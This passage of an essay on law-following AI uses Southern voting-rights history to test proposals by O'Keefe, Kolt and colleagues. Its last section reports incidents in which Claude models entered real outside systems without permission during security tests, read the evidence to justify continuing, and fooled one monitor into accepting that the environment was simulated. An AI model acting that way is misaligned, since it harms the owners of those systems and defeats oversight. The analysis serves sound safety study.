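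Officials who followed the law would have made a great difference in the South, where many of the worst abuses were illegal even then. They would have counted Black men's ballots honestly, arrested the leaders of lynch mobs and given white and Black applicants the same literacy test. But they would also have collected the poll tax, enforced segregation on Louisiana's trains and, before the Civil War, returned people who had escaped from slavery. Obedience to law protects people from illegal treatment by officials, but does much less to protect them from repeal, narrow court rulings or unfair rules that don't mention the group they harm.

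O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a company's own moral rules because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. This argument is weaker when the people a law harms had no real say in making it, as in Alabama in 1901. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that law is enough by itself. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues likewise call obedience to law a "lower bound" for other safeguards to build on.

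Perfect obedience might also prevent bad laws from changing. Homer Plessy broke Louisiana's law to challenge it, and civil rights protesters later broke many others. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and they leave open how strictly an AI should follow each law.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AIs could refuse to deal with any AI that cannot prove it follows the law, and that chips could block uncertified AIs from running. Law-following AIs would then provide the outside enforcement that humans might otherwise lack. This would require most of the powerful AIs to follow the law already, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge current training methods cannot guarantee. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, mention property rights for AIs as a possible alternative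 if law-following AI does not arrive in time.

### Who would interpret the law

An AI that obeys the law still needs a way to decide what the law requires. If it relied on its own judgment, it might reach conclusions that no human lawyer would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule, as long as it doesn't count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But an AI registrar in Montgomery in 1903 could have correctly predicted that Giles would lose, and would have kept refusing to register him.

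Many questions about government power never reach a court. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind executive branch officials, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle whether an AI should be able to refuse one. If AIs had to accept these interpretations, a president could change what the law means for every AI in the government. But letting AIs refuse would give their designers a power that the Constitution never gave them.

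A single judge might also change the law for all AIs at once. After Justice Bradley's ruling in 1874, convictions under the Enforcement Acts nearly stopped, but some prosecutors kept trying and won *Yarbrough* ten years later. AIs could apply such a ruling everywhere the same day. They would have applied *Brown v. Board of Education*, which school boards ignored for a decade, just as quickly. Law-following AIs would give courts the enforcement power that Holmes said they lacked, whether the courts used it well or badly.

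To reduce the risk, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about these AIs first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. This would guard against a single eccentric judge. It would probably not have helped Giles, because six Supreme Court justices ruled against him.

According to Kolt and colleagues, designers also have to decide whether an AI interpreting a law should keep close to its text or look to its purpose. In *Callais*, Alito and Kagan read the same section of the Voting Rights Act and reached opposite conclusions about Louisiana's map. If a company chose the method for AIs that draw or review such maps, it could affect who sits in Congress without anyone having voted on that choice.

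Eventually AIs may write much of the law they obey. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects them to draft, interpret and enforce it, and warns that they could make legal doctrine malleable. He hopes that humans and AIs will reshape the law together while preserving human control. But if AIs wrote the statutes and decided the cases, their obedience would protect humans only as long as the AIs wanted the law to protect them. Humans would again depend on AIs' goals, and law-following AI was supposed to avoid that dependence. Keeping human legislators and judges would help if they still understood the law well enough to disagree with their AI advisers.

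### How current models behave

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found two main problems, which were that the models tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing and that they would risk harm to finish a task.

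Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. The AIs were not trying to gain power or property. One model stopped when it realized that its target was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the test from earlier points. In another case, adding clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

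The incidents matter for law-following AI because whether an action is legal often depends on facts. O'Keefe and colleagues want an AI to make a good-faith effort to follow the law, not just rationalize its actions. A model that misreads the facts whenever they get in the way of its task could break the law while giving a lawful reason for every step. Southern registrars did something similar when they found fault with a Black applicant's answers. They usually knew what they were doing, though, and it is much less clear what the models knew.

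Four incidents are weak evidence about how often this happens. The models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of one incident, newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Some would have, but one type would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If humans relied on AIs to enforce their rights against other AIs, the enforcing AIs would have to be harder to persuade than that monitor was.
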